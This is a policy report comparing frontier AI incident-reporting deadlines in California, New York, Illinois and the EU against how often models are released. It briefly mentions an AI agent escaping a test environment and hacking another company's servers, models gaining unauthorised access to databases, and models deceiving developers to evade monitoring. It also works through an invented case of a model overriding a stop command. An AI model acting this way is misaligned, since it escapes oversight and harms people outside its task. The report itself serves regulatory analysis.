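# Incident reporting deadlines, analysis lags and frontier AI release cycles

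## Why the timing of incident reports matters

Incident reporting laws for frontier AI require the companies that build the most capable AI models to notify a public authority of certain serious events. These include a death that follows when a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. California enacted such a law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act contains its own version of the requirement.

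The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer fifteen days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The same developers now replace their leading models about every sixty days, sometimes a little more slowly. For example, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. It launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

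SB 53's fifteen-day reporting deadline covers only part of the delay between an incident and the state's analysis of it. The fifteen days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which may be weeks after it happened, and end when the report reaches the state. California's Office of Emergency Services must then review the report, but the law sets no deadline for that review. Even if a developer always reports on time, the state may not work out what went wrong with a model until customers have moved to the next one.

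On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general sued over the incident on 16 November, 118 days later (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the meantime, GPT-6 Astra had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of OpenAI's range (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks*), and GPT-6.2 Astra came out the day after the attorney general filed. A lawsuit takes longer to prepare than a warning, so the 118-day figure probably overstates how long a regulator would need to react to a report. SB 53's fifteen-day reporting deadline did not apply, because the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

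### Frontier models and their developers

"Frontier model" has an everyday meaning and a legal one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve as the base for many applications. Its examples from March 2025 came from five American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). OpenAI's example was o3. Over the next twenty months, at least three newer models led the company's range.

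SB 53 uses computing power to define frontier models because the definition has to be one that a court can apply. A foundation model qualifies if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. New York's law uses the same figure. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold can become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces this provision.

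### What an incident report is for

Governments can use an incident report in several ways, and the uses tolerate very different amounts of delay.

The most urgent use of an incident report is responding to the event itself. If an AI agent is still active on somebody else's network, an authority wants to know within hours. SB 53 shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report can be brief, since a date, a short description and a contact may be enough to bring in the right agency.

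Learning the cause of an incident takes longer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term single-incident causal analysis for reconstructing what happened in one case and why. The paper reviews several methods, including fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure through the conditions that could have produced it. It also describes a framework for AI agents by Ezell and colleagues (2025), in which the investigator looks first for faults in the system itself, such as in its training data, then for contributing circumstances, such as hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent was reading, and finally for the agent's own errors, such as misinterpreting a request. Much of this depends on activity logs, so an outside investigator needs the developer's cooperation. A finding about a cause stays useful for as long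 as the cause persists in models that people use, so one that arrives late, after a successor's release, is still worth having if the successor has the same fault.

Trends are even harder to identify, because no single report contains one. To see that a type of failure is becoming more common, an analyst needs many reports, classified consistently, and has to wait for incidents to accumulate. Sidhu and colleagues call this aggregate cross-incident analysis. They note that forecasting from incident records is established practice in fields such as aviation and epidemiology, while incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage. Release cycles interfere most with this kind of analysis, because by the time there are enough reports about one model to compare it with its predecessor, the developer may be about to replace it as its flagship.

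The state laws are vague about which of these uses the reports should serve. California's legislature found that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the sentence almost word for word but keeps only "monitor effectively". The omission might not mean much, since New York's office may still pass reports to other agencies and may weigh continuing risks when it does so.

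A report's purpose affects its timetable, because identifying a root cause takes longer than giving notice. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what reports should achieve. The European Commission's template is iterative, with a likely cause in the first version and the definitive one in the final report. SB 53 similarly lets a developer amend its initial filing. Under either arrangement, a short deadline produces early notice with little detail, and much of the explanation comes after the first report.

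### Six dates and the lags between them

Six dates mark the stages of an incident from occurrence to response. The table lists them for an invented example in which a developer releases a model on day 0 and its successor on day 60.

| Date | What happens | Day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The incident begins | 10 |
| Discovery | The developer learns of it | 30 |
| Report | The regulator receives the developer's report | 42 |
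| Start of analysis | An official begins work on the report | 49 |
| Finding | The official reaches a conclusion | 70 |
| Publication or action | The regulator publishes the finding or acts on it | 84 |

The *discovery lag* is the time from the event to the developer's learning of it, here 20 days. The *reporting window* is the time the law allows between discovery and report. In California it is normally 15 days, of which this developer used 12. The *analysis lag* starts when the regulator receives the report and ends with a finding, a publication or an action, so anyone who quotes an analysis lag has to say which. In the example it is 28 days to the finding and 42 to publication. Those 42 days consist of 7 in a queue, 21 of actual analysis and 14 in which officials check the text for trade secrets and security risks. The *total lag* is the sum:

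total lag = discovery lag + time taken to report + analysis lag = 20 + 12 + 42 = 74 days

Publication comes on day 84, 24 days after the successor went on sale, even though the developer has broken no rule. If the developer had reported the incident on the day it was discovered, the total lag would have fallen to 62 days and publication would have come on day 72, still after the successor's release. With a 62-day lag, even an incident on the day the original model was released would become public two days after the successor appeared. Halving the analysis lag would save 21 days, more than the entire reporting window. These results depend on the numbers assumed. If the regulator had published a week after receiving the report, publication would have come on day 49, 11 days before the successor's release.

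The six dates are not always easy to determine. An incident can last for weeks or recur, and Sidhu and colleagues list when a single incident begins and ends among the field's open problems. The Commission's template asks for a start date, an end date and a detection date without formally defining them, so the end date could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. One remedy Sidhu and colleagues mention is to have reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

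The California and New York statutes require the receiving office to set up a reporting mechanism that collects only four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither statute lists the date of discovery, even though California's fifteen-day deadline runs from it. Unless the offices ask for more than the statutes require, they won't be able to tell from the forms alone how long an incident went unnoticed or whether the developer reported it on time.

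Automated monitors catch many problems that no human team could find by hand, but Yan and colleagues (2025), whose figures Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. The discovery lag for those incidents depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem and tells the company.

### Who receives the reports

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file them confidentially. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to enforce its law and write rules under it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* states that fees on developers will pay for the office. Developers'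 duties under the New York law begin on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives incident reports about the most powerful general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety in each member state, receive reports about AI systems in uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as medical devices or recruitment.

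### The policymakers' evidence dilemma

The reasoning behind SB 53 depends on evidence arriving in time. The California study by Bommasani and colleagues took the central idea from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early have little evidence, and their measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The study therefore favoured policies that produce evidence, including public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and incident reporting, which it calls by the medical term "adverse event reporting".

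*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, restated the dilemma more sharply. By then, some hypothetical risks had become real: models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The report warns that premature rules may become entrenched as well as fail. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the problem, because the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check. It describes how California sorts incoming incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years.

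Collecting incident reports costs less than investigating them. Bommasani and colleagues name the capacity to investigate as one of three main challenges, and cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits would probably far exceed that cost. They also warn of underreporting, because compliance has been low even in some mandatory schemes, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines. Underreporting makes the measured lags look better than they are, because the average leaves out unreported incidents.

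How quickly officials need to analyse incident reports depends on the decision the evidence will inform. For the yearly review of California's definitions, an analysis finished after three months is early enough. Longer-term rule-making also allows for delay, though it continues to develop. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. A decision about whether a particular model needs tighter safeguards allows less delay. In the invented example, officials reached their finding on day 70, ten days too late to fix the fault before the successor's release.

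## What each law requires and when its clock starts

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report the same kinds of events but set different deadlines. The European Union has its own list of events and two sets of deadlines, one for AI systems in sensitive uses and one for the most powerful models. Most of the clocks start when a developer has learned a certain amount about what happened, so how quickly it investigates internally can matter more than the number of days in the statute.

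### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds, and a law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), gives the same list for New York:

- Someone without authorisation gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
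- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer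 or user.

Summaries sometimes overstate how broad the definition is. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage among the results of a loss of control, but the statutes list only death or bodily injury. Capitol News Illinois (2026) described the Illinois duty as covering any incident that could cause harm, but three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the break-in does not by itself trigger a report unless somebody gets hurt or the damage is enormous.

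Only the fourth kind of incident can give warning before anyone is harmed. It is also the hardest to recognise, because the developer has to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and its engineers may disagree.

### California: fifteen days from discovery

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert comparing the three state laws. Its fifteen-day reporting deadline applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed only 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum lists that deadline among the controversial provisions that legislators left out when they tried again in 2025.

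A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours from that discovery to notify an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. If a model were interfering with hospital equipment, the developer might call the local police, and Cal OES might not learn of it until the fifteen-day report arrived.

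The reporting section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, makes the fifteen-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one. A developer might read this as allowing the urgent notice to replace the ordinary report. The legislature seems unlikely to have meant this, since the state's own incident office would then miss the most dangerous cases.

California does not require developers to amend their reports, so the first report can be the only one, even if the developer wrote it before anyone understood what caused the incident.

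Cal OES may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so a developer using this route could comply with SB 53 without Cal OES receiving any report. New York closed that gap by requiring developers to send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time. Illinois does not require copies, but it can designate only a federal rule that also requires independent audits of developers.

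SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. New York and Illinois adopted the same requirement, but developers there need the authority's agreement to use a different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies covered by the New York law consider negotiating for less frequent summaries.

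The three months between summaries is longer than the roughly sixty days between one developer's leading models. A company could start using a new model internally just after sending one summary and have it on sale before the next was due. The summaries are also a poor substitute for incident reports because they cover only assessments the developer has carried out. But officials could use them to spot a risk that has not yet caused an incident, which they mostly cannot do with incident reports.

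### New York: 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments aligned much of the law with California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The reporting requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to all frontier developers whose models are available in the state.

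According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The wording doesn't settle which date governs when the two differ. The earlier date is safer to plan around, because a developer will usually have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, and the belief trigger would have no effect if the developer could always wait for the determination. The Department of Financial Services could settle the question through its rules, whereas California's law gives Cal OES no comparable power.

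As in California, New York's 72-hour window starts when the developer learns of the incident, not when it occurs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* at one point describes the window less precisely, as 72 hours following an incident.

New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, with the same choice of which authority to notify. Amended reports are optional in both states.

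### Illinois: 72 hours, with no wait for a determination

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in early July 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report and uses only the reasonable-belief trigger, which removes New York's ambiguity. Developers must send the report to both the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. The reporting form has the same four items as California's and New York's, and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger is also the same.

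Incident reporting under the Illinois act should start on 1 January 2027, the date Latham & Watkins give for the act as a whole taking effect, because the section on incident reports has no separate start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could suggest a later start, since it lists incident reporting in a sentence that opens with 1 January 2028. In the act itself, that date applies to the published safety framework and the annual audit.

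### Article 73: high-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system built on it. A recruitment tool that ranks job applicants is a system, and the language model that reads their CVs is a component of it. Article 73 covers incidents involving high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers those involving the most powerful general-purpose models. The two articles are easy to confuse because both concern "serious incidents" and share some deadlines.

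The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers much smaller events than the American one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, lists four kinds of outcome that an incident can lead to, directly or indirectly: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the developer has not lost control of anything.

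Under Article 73, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The article also sets maximum time limits, which run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer screening applicants.

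- For a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" of EU law that affects people in several member states, the limit is two days.
- For a death it is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause.
- For everything else it is fifteen days.

The provider may file an incomplete report first and a complete one later, though the article sets no deadline for the complete report. It must also investigate without delay, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that might interfere with a later inquiry into the cause. This requirement could be awkward for a company that wants to patch a fault overnight, but without it the patch might destroy evidence.

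Some incidents fall outside these rules because other legislation already covers them. If the system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires a report only when the incident breaches fundamental-rights obligations. A patient's death would normally be reported through the medical-device system instead.

Reports usually go to the market surveillance authority in the member state where the incident occurred. Under an amendment of July 2026, they go to the AI Office in Brussels if the same company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. This exception matters for frontier developers, but it does not cover several categories, including products under EU safety legislation and systems used in critical infrastructure.

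The same amendments complicated the start date of Article 73, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that listed-use systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them.

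It is less clear whether Article 73 was postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as covering sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives a start date of 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the article already applies. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so the first mandatory reports probably won't be due until December 2027.

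### Article 55: frontier models in the European Union

The postponement does not affect Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so some models fall under the EU rule but not the state ones. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

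The article has no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers show compliance, supplies one for each type of harm. A developer that has signed its safety and security chapter commits to sending an initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
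- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of the model's weights or a case in which the model copies them out itself;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73, and it covers events that the state laws mostly do not. A cyberattack can be serious enough to report under the Code even if it injures nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars.

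The EU AI Act may not cover some incidents with unreleased models inside a developer's own laboratory, because Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. The state laws were plainly written with such incidents in mind, since their reporting forms must cover whether an incident involved internal use.

The Code goes furthest beyond the state laws in its follow-up requirements. The developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. Those 60 days are about as long as the gap between two leading models, so a developer can meet the deadline and still deliver its analysis after the model's successor has gone on sale.

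A developer that has not signed the Code must still report without undue delay. It has to defend its own view of how long it may take, and the AI Office can compare that view with the Code's periods.

### How an internal inquiry can delay the report

Developers often have to investigate further after learning that something has happened. For example, a customer complains, an engineer finds odd entries in the logs, a safety team works out what the model did, and lawyers decide whether the result meets the statutory definition. The reporting clock starts at different points in this sequence under different regimes.

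The word "discovering" in California's law could refer to almost any of them. A court might well hold that a developer discovers an incident when it learns the basic facts. But the law refers to discovering a *critical safety incident*, so a developer could argue that it had discovered only an anomaly until its inquiry showed otherwise. This argument is strongest for deception by a model, because the definition calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk.

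Suppose a complaint arrives on day 0 and the developer takes 30 days to reach a conclusion. California's report is due on day 15 if discovery means receiving the complaint, or on day 45 if it means reaching the conclusion. If only a formal determination started New York's 72-hour clock, its report would be due on day 33, 18 days after the earlier California date, even though New York's deadline is shorter.

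The reasonable-belief test limits this problem because it depends on the facts the developer had, not the conclusion it drew from them. An investigator who later obtained the company's logs and messages might find that the engineers knew enough by day 8, which would make the report due on day 11. But companies still have to decide what is reasonable while they are unsure what happened, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to set up procedures for telling a technical bug from a critical safety incident within New York's 72 hours.

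Under Article 73, by contrast, a provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link, and the outer limit runs from when it becomes aware of the serious incident, whether or not the causal inquiry has finished. A provider might still delay by arguing that it knew about a death but not yet about a serious incident, since the definition requires that the system's failure led to the harm. The duty to report deaths on suspicion of a link makes this argument harder to sustain. The Code leaves even less room for delay because its clock starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, which it can often confirm from usage records well before it knows the cause.

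None of the state reporting provisions settles whose knowledge counts as the company's. A support agent may read a complaint weeks before it reaches anyone who could recognise its importance. A developer with a slow escalation process might believe it reported within the deadline, even though an employee had the facts much earlier.

The penalties give companies of this size only a modest financial incentive to resolve doubts quickly. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

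### One invented incident under every regime

An example set in 2028, when all the rules should be in force, shows how far apart the deadlines can be. A developer sells an emergency dispatch system built on its own frontier model. The system went on the EU market in January 2028, and ambulance services in the three American states use it too. The AI Act classifies dispatching emergency services as a high-risk use.

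On 1 March, in an EU country, the model ignores a stop command and sends an ambulance to the wrong address. A patient dies. This example assumes the incident is a loss of control under the state definition.

On 3 March the ambulance service finds the ignored command in its records and realises that the system contributed to the death. It tells the developer on 6 March. On 10 March the developer's engineers confirm from their logs that the model overrode the command. They also see that dispatch centres in the United States are running the same version, which puts other patients in imminent danger. An internal committee classifies the event as a critical safety incident on 24 March.

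| Rule | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour notice in all three states | Discovery of imminent danger, 10 March | 11 March |
| Illinois | Reasonable belief, 10 March | 13 March |
| New York | Reasonable belief, 10 March | 13 March |
| EU Article 73, if the deployer's awareness counts | Ambulance service aware, 3 March | 13 March |
| EU Article 73, if only the provider's counts | Developer aware, 6 March | 16 March |
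| EU Article 55 and the Code | Developer aware of the model's involvement, 6 March | 16 March |
| California, if discovery means learning the basic facts | Message from the ambulance service, 6 March | 21 March |
| California, if discovery means the formal conclusion | Committee's decision, 24 March | 8 April |

The dates are based on calendar days and do not include any extension for weekends. The Article 73 dates are also the latest possible. Because a death is involved, the developer should report as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause, probably on 6 March or soon after.

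If New York let the developer wait for the committee, the report would be due on 27 March, two weeks later than the table shows. California's date varies even more. If discovery meant the engineers' confirmation, the deadline would be 25 March, between the two dates in the table. On the latest reading, Cal OES would receive its report 38 days after the death, nearly two thirds of the way through a sixty-day release interval. The developer learned of the incident on 6 March, so the reporting time in the total-lag calculation would be 33 days, although the legal window is only fifteen.

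The urgent notice would not necessarily help Cal OES. On 11 March the developer might alert the public safety agencies that oversee the affected dispatch centres, and those agencies could protect patients by switching the system off. But Cal OES would still have nothing to analyse until the ordinary report arrived.

If the developer filed its initial report on 16 March and the incident was still unresolved, the Code would require an update by 13 April. If the developer instead resolved the incident on 31 March, its final report would be due by 30 May, 90 days after the death. Article 73 would also require a complete report but sets no deadline for it, and the three states would require nothing more.

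### The deadlines side by side

The table gives the ordinary deadline in each regime. All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

| Regime and start date | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to Cal OES | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Optional amended report |
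| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Optional amended report |
| Illinois, 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Optional amended report |
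| EU Article 73, in practice probably 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or, for many systems built on the provider's own model, the AI Office | Establishing a likely causal link, with an outer limit that runs from awareness | Immediately; at most 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date |
| EU Article 55 and the Code, 2 August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Under the Code, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

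## How long a model generation lasts, and what carries over to the next

The laws set reporting deadlines in days, but there is no agreed length for a generation of models. In 2026, the AI industry produced something new every thirteen hours by one count and every four months by another. Both counts are useful, so a regulator has to decide what counts as new before it can judge whether its warnings will arrive in time.

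### Four ways to count

Counting every release gives the shortest interval, and narrower lists give longer ones. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from dozens of companies, added about 1.8 new models a day in 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). In *Model Release Exhaustion*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz counted two new models every three days from the major laboratories. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted only flagships in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days. Including at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers shortened the interval to a little over six days.

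These figures help an agency estimate its workload. An office that sorts incident reports has to recognise every model they mention, and a testing institute has to decide how many new models it can examine. The figures are a poor guide to whether a warning comes in time, because most releases are cheaper variants or other companies' models, which do not replace the model in the report.

The release interval (the time between one developer's leading models) works better for that purpose, because only that developer can repair the reported model. If California receives a report about an OpenAI model, officials need to know when OpenAI will replace it, and a launch by Google makes no difference.

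Some people count changes at the top of the rankings instead. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026) put the average stay in first place at 41 days, but individual stays vary a great deal. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led one prominent ranking for about a week before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that on 24 July 2026 Claude Opus 5, which cost half as much as Fable 5, was ahead of it on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This count is useful for questions about the whole industry, such as which developer's model an institute should test next for a dangerous skill. It is a poor guide to how long people remain exposed to a model, because customers keep using a model after it drops to second place.

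Large steps in capability are rarer and harder to define. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) identified coding agents becoming reliable in November 2025, models becoming able to reach a stated goal by brute force in June and July 2026, and a jump in 3D modelling and game design in September and October. This is one experienced user's judgement, and Willison was undecided about whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth. Tunguz counted gains of three to five points on the Artificial Analysis index and found about one step a quarter.

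The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress without defining what counts as a step. It estimates a "time horizon" for cyber tasks, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. Even at the February rate, the horizon would grow by about a third in sixty days and almost sixfold in a year. A measure like this suits decisions about thresholds and definitions. For example, each of California's yearly reviews of its definition of a frontier model would deal with models far more capable than those at the previous review.

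A developer can release models more often without making faster progress. Suppose it used to release a model every sixty days, each six points better than the last on some index, and now releases one every twenty days, each two points better. An analyst has a third as long to study each model before the next release, but each model also differs less from the last, so findings about one are more likely to hold for the next.

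Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, and prepared its data in four ways to account for more frequent releases. The first version included only models that beat every earlier model, and the second included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records, so that frequent releases alone could not look like faster progress. Three of the four capability measures showed an acceleration, and the main conclusions held in all four versions of the data, so more frequent releases do not explain all of the acceleration.

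### Leading models from August 2025 to November 2026

The release dates in the table below are the first day of each model's rollout, even where access spread gradually. For example, GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations first and reached paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI's sequence begins with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and 9to5Mac places GPT-5.1 in November. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, a week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). For Anthropic, headlessmode's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the dates of the first two Opus models in the table. LiteLLM, a software project that gives applications a common connection to many models, announced same-day support for Opus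 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The dates of the next three models come from 新智元, and the date of Fable 5.1 comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Where the exact date is unknown, the table gives the month or the latest possible date and measures the interval from the last exact date.

| Line | Model | Release | Interval in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
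| | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 since GPT-5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | by April 2026 | |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 133 since GPT-5.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 133 since GPT-5.5 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
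| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| Anthropic, Fable | Claude Fable 5 | by 11 June 2026 | |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | at least 82 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | by 9 November 2026 | at most 69 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | by March 2026 | |
| | Gemini 4 | between 26 September and 24 November 2026 | at least 179 since Gemini 3.1 Pro |

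The five intervals between Opus releases average 60 days. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in seven steps over 467 days, an average of 67 days per step, or 58 if GPT-5.3 also counts as a leading model. Google's figure is less informative because it spans a whole-number version change and any update in between would shorten it.

Anthropic's figures depend heavily on whether Opus and Fable count as one line or two. Opus is the cheaper family, but its newest model has at times ranked above the newest Fable. Anthropic released six new models across the two families between 16 April and 9 November at the latest, or one every 35 days or less. 新智元, which also combines the families, found that Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. For incident analysis, it makes more sense to count the families separately, because a new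 Fable does not fix a fault in the Opus model a customer is using.

### How quickly users switch

A model stays in use after its successor arrives, and some groups of users switch much faster than others. The fastest rate comes from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and runs a gateway for sending requests to many laboratories' models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Vercel put the half-life of a model at six weeks and found most traffic on models less than two months old.

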